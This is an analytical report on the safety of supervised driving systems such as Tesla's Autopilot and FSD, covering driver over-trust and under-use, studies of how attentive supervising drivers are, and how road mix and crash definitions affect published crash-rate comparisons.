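A company could truthfully say that its system cuts this fleet's crashes by 70%, even though a crash investigator could show that in most of the remaining crashes the driver wasn't watching, and that people who use the system that way are in great danger. By adding "when used correctly", the company could advertise the figure for only the miles when drivers were paying attention, which are 20 times safer than driving by hand.

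The average crash rate depends heavily on how common over-trust is. If miles driven with over-trust rose from 5% to 10% of the total, the crash rate would nearly double, even though most of the driving would be as careful as before. At about 19%, driver and machine together would be no safer than the driver alone. A test with careful drivers would not detect this, and neither would a survey of whether owners usually pay attention, because in this example they usually do.

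### Does misuse make a product less safe?

Someone could object that the careless 5% have only themselves to blame. A commenter under *Teslas probably aren't safer when on Autopilot* argued that we shouldn't call a product less safe because people deliberately misuse it. The commenter added that drivers also stop paying attention with cruise control on, and we don't blame cars for having it. Another reader asked why carmakers shouldn't then also have to cap speeds at 85 mph or block phone signals.

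Templeton replied by asking how many drivers really choose to run the risk. The driver in a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, had noticed and complained that the car had trouble at a particular off-ramp. Yet when the car later steered toward the barrier there, the driver didn't take the wheel. It's hard to describe that as an intentional decision. Nordhoff and colleagues draw a similar distinction between putting a weight on the steering wheel, which seems to be a knowing violation, and using Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for, which may come from misunderstanding or inexperience.

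The crash rate should include even crashes caused by deliberate misuse. Doctors give two failure rates for contraceptives, one for perfect use and one for typical use. Someone deciding which method to recommend to the public needs the typical-use rate, because it reflects how people will actually use the method. Premise 2 is also about typical use, so a crash counts whether the driver misused the system deliberately, was tired or was confused.

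The objection is stronger when the question is what the maker should have done. Koopman concedes that no carmaker can stop every owner who is determined to cheat, and asks only for reasonable efforts against foreseeable misuse, because "that blame will not stop the next crash". Templeton says that a maker should take easy steps to avoid deaths unless the burden is high, and that driver monitoring was already well established in 2020.

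Cruise control also differs from a supervised driving system in that the driver still has to steer, and so has to keep looking at the road. A system that steers removes that reason to look, and every mile it drives well makes looking seem less necessary. The misuse is therefore partly an effect of the product. A phone also distracts drivers, but it doesn't make the distraction feel harmless by taking over the steering.

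### Why over-trust differs from ordinary risk compensation

People may drive less carefully when their car feels safer, an effect called risk compensation. Liu and Hiraoka include it in their model of the driver, using the theory of risk homeostasis. In this theory, drivers take more risk when they perceive less risk than they are willing to accept. If this were literally true, drivers with seat belts or anti-lock brakes would speed up until the old level of risk returned, and no safety device would do much good.

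Even someone who rejects the strong theory can think that drivers compensate a little. A device still makes them safer if its benefit outweighs that compensation. Suppose a seat belt halves the chance of dying in a crash. Its wearer would have to crash twice as often to cancel the benefit, and the belt holds a careless driver as firmly as a careful one. Emergency braking also works when the driver isn't looking, as it is meant to. But a supervised driving system in the valley protects people only if the driver keeps paying attention, and a driver who feels safe gives up attention first.

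The system also changes what drivers learn from looking away. Someone driving by hand who looks down for ten seconds will probably drift out of the lane, and the fright discourages them from doing it again. With the system on, the car stays in its lane, so the driver comes to think that looking down is safe.

For the same reason, over-trust can not only cancel a system's benefit but also leave drivers worse off than with no system at all, as in the middle row of the table. If drivers perceived the risk correctly, compensating for it would at worst put them back where they started. But nobody perceives the risk of an error that the machine hasn't made yet, so drivers can relax too far. Risk homeostasis also concerns the risk that the driver accepts, which a pedestrian may not have accepted.

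### What under-use costs

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that people often under-use automated aids as well as over-relying on them. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night operators turned off the automatic control when no managers were there to stop them.

Under-use could lose most of the system's safety benefit. Suppose the mixed fleet, which has 0.595 crashes per million miles with the system on, uses it for only 10% of its miles. Owners drive the other 90% by hand, with 2 crashes per million miles. The total is then 1.86 crashes per million miles, about 7% fewer than if the system didn't exist. If owners used it for every mile, just as carefully, crashes would fall by 70%.

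With these invented numbers, under-use reduces the saving far more than over-trust does. Eliminating over-trust while use stayed at 10% would raise the saving from 7% to 9.5%. Doubling use to 20%, with the same level of over-trust, would raise it to 14%. People rarely notice the loss from under-use because the news doesn't report crashes in manually driven cars as ones FSD might have prevented.

The calculation generously assumes that the system would help equally on every mile. Under-use means leaving the system off where using it would have lowered the risk, and drivers often have good reason to switch it off. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) also distinguishes disengagements started by the driver from those started by the system. If owners drive by hand mainly on the roads where the machine does worst, some of those 90% of miles are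 not under-use. For a driver and system at the bottom of the valley, leaving the system off prevents crashes.

Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose a driver is dangerously inattentive in one minute out of 1,000. A monitoring camera catches every such minute, but also gives a false warning in 1% of the other minutes. Over 1,000 minutes, the driver gets one correct warning and about ten false ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes how people come to comply less with such an alarm, the "cry-wolf" effect. Templeton reports that Tesla's old wheel sensor sometimes nagged drivers who were holding the wheel and watching the road. A driver tired of the warnings can ignore them or turn the whole system off.

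Musk complained about the second reaction on an earnings call that Fortune (2025) covered in January of that year. He said that people were switching to manual driving to check their text messages "so the computer doesn't yell at them", and steering with their knees, which he called "significantly less safe". That is plausible for someone who is going to text anyway. Electrek reports that by the end of the year, Musk was asked whether FSD allowed texting while driving and said it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Tesla's manual still told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Fortune (2025) in December that condoning texting completely undermines the purpose of a Level 2 system.

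Whether permission to text would reduce crashes depends on who uses it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that texting while driving by hand causes 40 crashes per million miles, and texting with the system on causes 10. Every million texting miles that move from hand driving to the system then prevent 30 crashes. But if drivers who were careful start texting because it is allowed, their crashes rise from 0.1 to 10 per million miles. Permission therefore increases crashes overall if drivers start texting on more than about three careful miles for each texting mile that moves to the system. Strict monitoring reduces over-trust but may annoy owners into using the system less. In the mixed fleet, monitoring that ended all over-trust would still prevent more crashes than it caused unless owners drove about a quarter fewer miles with the system on.

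Alarming publicity can also discourage people from using a system that would have protected them. *Tesla CEO*, an Associated Press story from 2016, quotes Musk telling journalists that if a negative article dissuades people from using autonomous vehicles, "you're killing people". His argument holds if the system reduces deaths. Suppose the owners in the mixed fleet drive a billion miles a year, 10% of them with the system on, and have 1,860 crashes. If a frightening article makes both careful and careless owners cut their use by a fifth, they will have 28 more crashes a year, some of which may be fatal.

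But an article about drivers who died while looking at their phones might mostly affect other drivers who look at theirs. If drivers went back to driving attentively by hand only on the miles where they over-trust the system, there would be 40 fewer crashes. There would be even fewer crashes if they kept the system on and watched the road on those miles. A journalist who wants to avoid doing harm could therefore report how the crashes happened and say plainly that the system needs an attentive driver, without telling every owner to switch it off.

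## What studies of supervising drivers have found

Every miss rate so far in this report has been invented. Real rates are hard to measure on public roads, because dangerous errors are rare and nobody can be sure whether a corrected error would have ended in a crash. Most researchers have therefore measured something related, such as where drivers look, what they do with their hands or how soon they brake. A few have made the machine fail on purpose and counted the drivers who caught the failure.

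### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The classic experiment comes from aviation psychology. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers had to catch. Its reliability was constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Volunteers with the constant system caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the variable system caught about four-fifths. The problem largely disappeared when volunteers only had to watch the gauges.

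People seem to stop checking a machine that performs consistently mainly when they have something else to do. A driver on an empty motorway has no other task unless they bring one, but nearly all drivers have a phone with them.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied 76 drivers on a test track. Each supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about 30 minutes and then failed to react to an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders kept drivers watching the road and holding the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes.

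A driver steering by hand who sees a stationary car knows what to do, but a supervising driver also has to work out whether the system has detected it. There is no sign that the system has missed the car until it should have begun to brake. If the system has handled everything for half an hour, waiting a little longer to see whether it brakes seems reasonable.

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a field study, was more reassuring. Fridman, Brown and colleagues at MIT recorded Tesla owners over about 323,000 miles, 112,000 of them with Autopilot on, and examined nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot switched off. They concluded that even with this much use, drivers remained functionally vigilant, meaning that they still noticed and dealt with situations that needed them.

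Both results can be right. Autopilot in those years often needed help, so its owners regularly practiced taking over, whereas the car in Victor and colleagues' study had given its drivers no reason to expect trouble. Autopilot owners had also chosen their own cars and had time to learn where the system did badly. But 112,000 miles is a short distance for judging rare errors. A driver who averages one accident per 500,000 miles has about an 80% chance of driving 112,000 miles without one. The MIT result is good evidence that drivers handled the problems they often met, but weak evidence about how they would handle an error that occurs once in 50,000 miles.

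### Four weeks with the same car

Laboratory and test-track studies cannot show how an owner's habits change over time, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has worked with MIT's AgeLab to lend people cars fitted with cameras for four weeks. In one trial, ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), after a month with the system the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

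The second number is probably less worrying than it sounds, because drivers who almost never take both hands off the wheel may still do so rarely at 17 times the rate. *Rinse and repeat*, a 2024 manuscript by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, reports on a later trial of the same model with 29 other people. They had both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of all highway driving, with or without automation. Distraction was much more common, taking up between 12% and 23% of drivers' highway time, depending on the group, as they handled phones, food, car controls and the like.

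That trial had three groups because Volvo's dealers updated the cars' software twice during it. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first two groups, of ten people each, were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second two weeks than in the first two. The nine people in the third group were highly distracted from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system.

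The third group differed from the first two in three ways. They had the newest software, including more urgent warnings, which might have been expected to help. The researchers had recruited them for their high highway mileage. And while the first two groups heard mostly about the system's limits in training, the third heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. With nine people and three differences at once, nobody can tell which mattered. Reagan and colleagues suggest that heavy use on the roads where the system works best may have brought the distraction on sooner. The training seems at least as likely an explanation.

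These results don't measure how often drivers miss a failure, because nobody made the Volvos fail. A driver who is eating may still notice the car drifting out of its lane. The IIHS trials and the MIT field study can be reconciled if drivers look away on easy stretches and look back when the road gets difficult. People do this when driving by hand, and it is sensible if the machine's errors come where the driver expects them. But a supervised driving system can also fail on a stretch that looks easy to a human, where a driver who has learned to relax may be looking at a phone.

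### When the machine fails without warning

A simulator study in Munich comes closest to measuring a miss rate for city driving. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people make the same 25-minute simulated commute five times over about two weeks. The car handled traffic lights, crossings and parked cars itself, and the drivers could keep their hands off the wheel. An eye tracker warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a stretch, or for ten seconds in any thirty.

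Near the end of the fifth drive, the car came to a construction barricade in its own lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres before it. The car did not respond to either. The display still showed the system as active, and no warning sounded. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barricade.

Three of the 45 drivers hit it, a miss rate of 6.7% for this one error. Another nine came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it. With a sample this small, the true miss rate for similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 18%.

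By the earlier inequality, if a driver crashes once per 500,000 miles alone and misses 6.7% of the machine's dangerous errors when supervising, the pair is safer only if the machine averages more than about 33,000 miles between such errors. That threshold falls to 7,000 miles if the driver misses 1.4% of the errors and rises to about 90,000 if the driver misses 18%. An experiment with 45 people can't narrow this range much, but it suggests that a machine that makes a dangerous error every 5,000 miles, as in the first worked example, would need much better supervision than these drivers gave.

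The rate on real roads may be lower, because nobody can get hurt in a simulator and because the researchers had put a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach and asked people to make the journey as comfortable as possible. But the drivers knew that this was the last session and, perhaps because they expected a surprise, looked away for shorter periods than in the previous two, which would have improved the result. The failure was also an easy one, with a large obstacle, a sign and almost six seconds to respond. A driver whose car has stopped at a red light and suddenly sets off has less time to respond and fewer visible cues.

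For 22 of the Munich drivers, the car handled everything in the first four drives. For the other 23, each of those drives included five situations the car couldn't handle, such as certain left turns or heavy rain, and the car signaled the driver to take over four seconds before it switched off. The second group trusted the system less, at 3.2 on a five-point scale against 3.5, and reacted faster when it later failed without a signal.

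| | Car had handled everything | Car had often asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Stepped in only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

This is what we would expect from the valley of degraded supervision, though the evidence is thin. A difference of one collision means nothing by itself, and the researchers tested the two groups half a year apart instead of assigning people at random. The difference in reaction times is better evidence. It means a carmaker could make supervision worse by removing the moments when the car asks for help, even if the car then drives more of the route correctly.

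*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulator experiment, in which 24 people supervised a car as it overtook slower traffic on a country road. On every automated trip, each under two minutes long, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so the drivers had little chance to grow complacent. The researchers had also told them beforehand that the system might cause collisions. The experiment compared two ways of sharing control. In *traded control*, the machine steers alone until the driver pushes the wheel hard enough to take over. In *haptic shared control*, both apply force to the wheel all the time, and the driver can feel which way the machine is steering.

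Drivers reacted much later under traded control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and came closer to the motorcyclist. So even when drivers expected failures, how quickly they corrected them depended on whether their hands were already doing something. They judged this poorly, since later reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of having enough control. All participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university, and the car's speed was fixed, so the exact size of the difference would probably not be the same in a production car.

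### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

Carmakers and regulators mostly judge attention by where the driver looks. The crashes that Victor and colleagues studied suggest that this isn't enough, and a newer experiment shows a gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it in drivers who didn't crash. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), 48 people drove through a simulated town, sometimes by hand and sometimes with a hands-off system. About once a minute, a pedestrian walked towards the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across it. The researchers told everyone that the system couldn't respond to hazards.

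When a pedestrian really did step out or a car really did turn, drivers looked at it about equally early in both modes. But they braked or steered later with the system on:

| Hazard | First action when driving by hand | First action with the system on | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the danger began | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
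| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

When driving by hand, people tended to slow down just in case, but with the system on they waited to see what would happen. With the system on, they were also less likely to react to pedestrians who walked up to the kerb and stopped. One could defend the waiting, since most pedestrians do stop and every intervention switches the system off, but the driver loses a second of margin each time, or about 13 metres at 30 mph. These drivers also knew that the system would not respond to the pedestrians.

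*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a 2025 paper on warning sounds, cites earlier experiments in which hands-off drivers let their gaze wander more and looked less at the centre of the road. Lee and colleagues' drivers may have done better because their drives lasted only about nine minutes and had a hazard every minute, whereas an owner on a quiet commute gets far less reward for looking.

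*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents the best record of what drivers do when they step in on real roads, covering 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The drivers ran openpilot, open-source software that can either drive a car or record what the factory system does. Wang and Zhou excluded unclear cases and takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, then studied the remaining 6,206.

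In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to brake or steer before the system switched off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When the driver braked, the time to collision was shortest an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Taking over is therefore the start of the correction, and a driver can notice an error and respond to it but still be too late.

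Wang and Zhou also fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the vehicle ahead was looming faster than it would have if the car had braked like the modelled driver. They seem to compare the machine's braking with their own and step in when it brakes later than they would like. This works well when the machine approaches a queue too fast, but badly when it makes a sudden error, because drivers have nothing to compare until the machine acts.

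Their data can't show how often drivers miss the system's errors, because a driver who never noticed an error made no takeover to record. Drivers also take over for reasons other than dangerous errors. The Tesla owners whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed sometimes switched the system off because a passenger was uneasy, they were embarrassed by the car's behavior, or they felt like driving.

### Tesla's attention figures

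Tesla has data on far more driving than any of these researchers, and uses it to argue that its customers pay attention. Its main figure, from late 2025 and included in the European dossier, is that 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD came within seven seconds of a monitoring warning. The share was 2.8% off the highway and 2.2% on it. These warnings include requests to put hands on the wheel. Requests to look at the road came before only 0.6% of lane changes.

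If the seven seconds before a lane change are typical of driving with FSD, a warning in 2.5% of such periods means a warning about every four and a half minutes. A request to look at the road would come about every 19 minutes. But drivers may look up when the indicator comes on, in which case warnings would be more frequent at other times. Tesla gives no equivalent figure for driving by hand, so the 2.5% can't show whether FSD makes people more or less attentive.

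A monitor also counts only the inattention it detects. The one in the Munich simulator followed a United Nations rule and allowed glances away from the road of up to five seconds. Someone who read a message for four seconds before every lane change could therefore cause no warnings, although a car at 60 mph travels more than 100 metres in that time. The monitor also would not detect someone who looked straight ahead while thinking about work. The 2.5% is therefore a minimum for inattention before lane changes, and the true figure could be several times higher. But a driver who has just had a warning may be more alert when the lane change begins, so the 2.5% may include some drivers who were ready.

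Tesla also studied where its own engineering drivers looked during 28,307 lane changes in Europe. With FSD, 92% of drivers made at least one relevant check before crossing the line, whether moving left or right. When driving by hand, 91% did so before moving left and 81% before moving right. A glance at the car's screen counted as a relevant check, which makes the standard easier to meet. Tesla calls the results strong evidence against over-reliance. They are good evidence that supervising needn't make people stop checking, but these were trained drivers in test vehicles, and IIHS's trials suggest that ordinary people change over weeks of using a system on their own. Tesla says that rides with people without safety-driver training gave consistent results, but people on a demonstration drive also know that someone is watching.

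The drowsiness figures compare FSD with driving by hand more directly. On North American highways in 2025, the cabin monitoring recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million miles with FSD and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles by hand. The rate with FSD was 0.44 events per thousand miles, about a third of the 1.34 recorded by hand.

FSD may make driving less tiring, as Tesla argues, because the driver has less to do. But Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data don't control for time of day, and people are sleepier at night. If drivers use FSD more on daytime trips, the figure overstates the benefit, and if they switch it on when they feel tired, the figure understates it. The way Tesla detects drowsiness could also skew the figure. Tesla says its drowsiness warning responds to "fatigued driving patterns" seen through the cabin camera. If the warning depends even partly on how a person handles the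 car, someone who isn't steering will show fewer signs of fatigue. Fewer drowsy drivers also may not mean a lower miss rate, because a driver can be wide awake and watching a film.

### Does monitoring lower the miss rate?

Driver monitoring should help drivers catch the system's errors, up to a point. A driver who isn't looking at the road can't see a red light, and a warning that makes them look up gives them a chance to see it. The experiments don't establish how many errors drivers catch because of the monitor, or whether drivers learn to avoid its warnings without supervising any better.

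The second IIHS trial from 2024 had discouraging results. Fourteen people who had never used such a system drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel, and it gave 3,858 warnings, about half of them to people who had at least one hand on the wheel. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which these escalated to stronger alarms fell by 64%.

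In the seconds around the warnings, the cameras showed drivers looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often as the weeks went by. Drivers had learned to respond quickly to the warning, so the second number alone would wrongly suggest that they had become more attentive. IIHS nevertheless concludes that escalating alarms are very effective at changing what drivers do, so the fault may lie in what this car required of them.

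Tesla now uses a cabin camera, and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes is surely a better monitor than a sensor in the steering wheel. Carmakers have been slow to make full use of this technology. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, from March 2024, reported that no system's safeguards did well in every category, though each category had at least one system that did.

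Even with a good camera, a driver monitor can warn too late. In the Munich study, a driver who looked down just as the car passed the sign could have looked away for five seconds without a warning, and would then have had 0.8 seconds left before the barricade. The monitor did seem to limit the total time that drivers looked away, which stayed at about 20% in all five drives. But in the group whose car handled everything, single glances away from the road tended to get longer over the first four drives. Nkusi and colleagues didn't test this trend statistically, but they suggest that monitors should count glances longer than a second and adapt to how the driver has behaved so far.

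The other gap, which Victor and colleagues found, is that a driver can look at the obstacle and do nothing. Stricter limits on glances would not help with this. Suppose a driver misses half of the machine's errors when looking away and 5% when looking at the road. If the driver looks away 20% of the time, the miss rate is 14%. A monitor that cuts the time spent looking away to 5% would lower the miss rate to about 7%. But even a monitor that kept the driver's eyes on the road all the time would leave the miss rate at 5%, which is too high if the machine makes enough errors.

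Getting lower than that requires the driver to expect to act. Some of the experiments suggest that a carmaker might encourage this by having the car request help more readily or by letting the driver steer along with it. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers reacted faster to unannounced failures with their hands on the wheel than with them off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners whose cars let them make small steering corrections without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and people who like to steer may buy such cars, but the finding is consistent with George and colleagues' result. European approval of hands-off driving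 in FSD takes the opposite approach and relies on the camera to compensate for drivers having their hands off the wheel.

To test camera monitors directly, researchers would give half of their drivers a monitor and the other half none, make the machine fail once for every driver after several weeks, and count the crashes. None of the studies here did this, perhaps because it would take so many drivers. If the miss rate without a monitor were 6.7%, the same as the rate in Munich with one, reliably showing that a monitor halved it would take more than 600 drivers in each group.

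## What crash figures can and cannot show

Crash records avoid the main difficulty with studies of supervising drivers. The crash rate of cars with the system on already reflects every error that drivers failed to correct, so nobody has to estimate the miss rate. But comparing crashes per mile with the system on and off isn't enough to test premise 2, because drivers don't switch these systems on at random. They use them more on some roads than on others, they may avoid them in snow, and many car owners never buy them. A system with no effect on safety could therefore have a much lower crash rate than driving by hand, and a system that improves safety could have a higher one.

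### Autopilot on the freeway

For the last quarter of 2019, Tesla reported one accident per 3.07 million miles with Autopilot on. Teslas that people drove by hand, with active safety features, had one per 2.10 million miles. Cars on Autopilot went 46% further between accidents, but they drove most of their miles on freeways, where drivers don't have to turn left across oncoming traffic.

In *Teslas probably aren't safer when on Autopilot*, Templeton tried to compare freeway driving with freeway driving. MIT data put about 94% of Autopilot miles and 40% of other miles on freeways. Tesla had declined to break down its accidents by type of road, so Templeton assumed that they were three times as frequent per mile off the freeway, as deaths are. The calculation is then:

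*freeway miles per accident = miles per accident × (freeway share + 3 × share off the freeway)*

This gives 2.10 × (0.40 + 3 × 0.60), or about 4.6 million miles, for driving by hand and 3.07 × (0.94 + 3 × 0.06), or about 3.4 million, for Autopilot. On these assumptions, a Tesla on a freeway drove about a quarter fewer miles between accidents with Autopilot than without it.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that crashes are 3 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) replaces the 3 with a ratio measured in a study that recorded 3,500 American drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. These drivers had 386 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, a ratio of 2.01. With that ratio, the 2019 figures become about 3.3 million freeway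 miles per accident with Autopilot and 3.4 million by hand. Autopilot has the lower accident rate only if the ratio is below about 1.9.

Two other ratios are worth trying, and they give opposite answers:

| Crash rate off the freeway, relative to on it | Source of the ratio | Million freeway miles per accident, Autopilot | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Airbag crashes in the study of 3,500 drivers | 3.1 | 2.0 |
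| 2.01 | Severe and police-reportable crashes in the same study | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | Templeton's assumption, based on deaths | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 | Tesla's major collisions by hand, 2025 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The ratio of 0.9 is the weakest of the four, because it is based on only about nine airbag crashes. The ratio of 3.5 comes from the European dossier that Tesla published in 2026. When people drove Teslas by hand with active safety features, they had 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.75 on all other roads. Like Tesla's 2019 accident figures, these rates count only crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint. The ratio of 3.5 is probably the best for the purpose, though it describes a newer fleet and Tesla may define highways differently from MIT.

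Goodall applied the road adjustment to 11 quarters, from July 2018 to March 2021. Before the adjustment, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower than the rate by hand. Afterwards it was 10% lower on average, and higher in two of the quarters. Even that 10% depends on the ratio used. With Tesla's later ratio of 3.5, Autopilot's crash rate over the same quarters is 34% higher than the rate by hand, or 14% higher if we also replace Goodall's estimate that 30% of miles by hand were on freeways with the 46% in Tesla's dossier. The published figures could therefore support a lower, equal or higher crash rate for Autopilot, depending on a ratio that only Tesla could calculate.

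Tesla owners include few of the young drivers who crash most, so Goodall estimated what their crash rates would be if they had the same age mix as American drivers in general. This adjustment raised the rates by about 11%. It applies to Autopilot and to driving by hand alike, so it matters when comparing Teslas with other cars but is little help in judging Autopilot itself. Koopman and Widen cite the 11% as the effect of switching Autopilot on, which Goodall did not claim.

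### When the baseline moved

In January 2023, Tesla revised all its past crash rates, saying it had found duplicated crashes, invalid mileage records and events in which no restraint had deployed. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the old figures with the new ones. The Autopilot rates changed by 3.6% on average. The rates for driving by hand changed much more, because Tesla had merged the categories for driving with and without active safety features.

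A merged rate should lie between the two rates it combines. In seven of the 11 quarters Goodall could compare, the merged rate was higher than both. In the second quarter of 2020 it did lie between them, but the rates imply that 86% of manually driven miles were driven without active safety features. That is hard to believe, since emergency braking is on by default at the start of every drive in a Tesla. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data and different rules for classifying crashes, but couldn't confirm any of them.

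This matters for the most favourable reanalysis of Autopilot. *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024) applied Goodall's road adjustment to figures taken from Tesla's website in May 2023. It found that Autopilot had a consistently lower crash rate on highways than driving by hand, and that the difference was statistically significant. But it used the revised figures, in which the average rate by hand had risen from 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles in cars with active safety features to 71.3 in the merged category. The higher baseline makes Autopilot look much better by comparison.

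### What counts as a crash

Comparing Teslas with other cars is also difficult because organizations count different kinds of crashes. Tesla's chief financial officer said in July 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. In May 2026, Reuters' *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* showed that Tesla had compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with American crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many cars need towing after crashes too mild to set off an airbag. According to Reuters, this error alone tripled the claimed advantage, and Tesla could have used the airbag crashes in the same federal data. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called it misleading marketing.

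Tesla defends its choice by saying that, of the federal databases, the one on tow-away crashes is closest in severity to its major collisions. It also says that comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is the most direct test, which is surely right, as its latest figures show. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports them for the 12 months before an update in October 2026. North American Teslas drove 9.48 billion miles with FSD and had 1,579 major collisions, or one per 6.0 million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one per 2.0 million miles, and Tesla estimates one per 0.66 million for the average American vehicle.

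Tesla advertises the ninefold gap between the first and last of these numbers. But a Tesla driven by hand goes three times as far between airbag crashes as the average American vehicle does by Tesla's estimate, so only the other factor of three could be due to FSD. If the factor of three that Reuters found applies to these figures too, the average American vehicle goes about 2 million miles between such crashes, the same as a Tesla driven by hand. That would be unimpressive for Teslas, which are on average 4.1 years old, against 12.8 for vehicles nationwide, according to HeadTopics' *Tesla's FSD Safety Claims Under Fire*, a summary of the Reuters investigation.

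Even a consistent definition leaves some crashes out. Tesla counts a minor collision if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without an airbag deploying. A two-tonne car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses only about 2 km/h from the impact, so a fatal crash could fall below Tesla's threshold unless a restraint deploys or hard braking adds enough to the speed change. This affects both FSD and manual driving, but it means Tesla's collision rates mostly describe crashes with other vehicles and solid objects.

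### FSD against the same cars driven by hand

The dossier gives the breakdown by road that Templeton had asked for. It covers January to October 2025, and RDW took part in a months-long audit of the crash and mileage records. The table shows major collisions per million miles in North America. The last column gives the plausible range for the true reduction if chance is the only source of error.

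| Road | By hand, with active safety features | With FSD | FSD collisions | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.21 | 0.12 | 142 | 45% | 34–54% |
| Main through roads | 0.46 | 0.14 | 29 | 69% | 55–78% |
| Main streets in towns | 0.76 | 0.38 | 162 | 50% | 41–57% |
| Local roads | 1.00 | 0.60 | 49 | 40% | 21–55% |

These data are much better than anything Tesla had published about Autopilot. If we pool all miles regardless of road type, the crash rate is 61% lower for FSD than for manual driving. If we adjust the manual rate to match the mix of roads where drivers used FSD, the reduction is 49%. Road type explains part of the raw gap, but far less than it did for Autopilot, because drivers now use FSD on every kind of road.

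The same correction should make us cautious about figures that Tesla publishes without a breakdown. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* reports that, over a year in Australia and New Zealand, Teslas had one collision per 1.78 million km with FSD and one per 1.07 million km by hand, a reduction of 40%. If drivers there chose where to use FSD as North Americans do, and their roads varied as much in danger, adjusting for road choice would leave a reduction of about 26%. For the European Union, ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that crashes are 4.1 times less likely with FSD, based on 100 million km. At FSD's North American rates, that distance would produce only about 12 major collisions and 38 minor ones, which are few crashes to support a figure as precise as 4.1.

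The year-on-year figures are some of the best evidence in Tesla's favour. In 2024, FSD's major collision rate was only 13% below the rate for manual driving on main streets in towns, and slightly above it on local roads. A year later, it was 50% lower on main streets and 40% lower on local roads, while the manual rates had barely changed. FSD mileage had also grown about 4.5-fold, with a larger share of it off the highway. If FSD's low crash rate came only from drivers saving it for easy trips, we might expect the rate to rise as they used it more widely. Tesla credits better software, which is plausible. But the drivers who joined in 2025 may also have been more careful than the earlier enthusiasts, and the 2024 figure for local roads is based on only 14 collisions.

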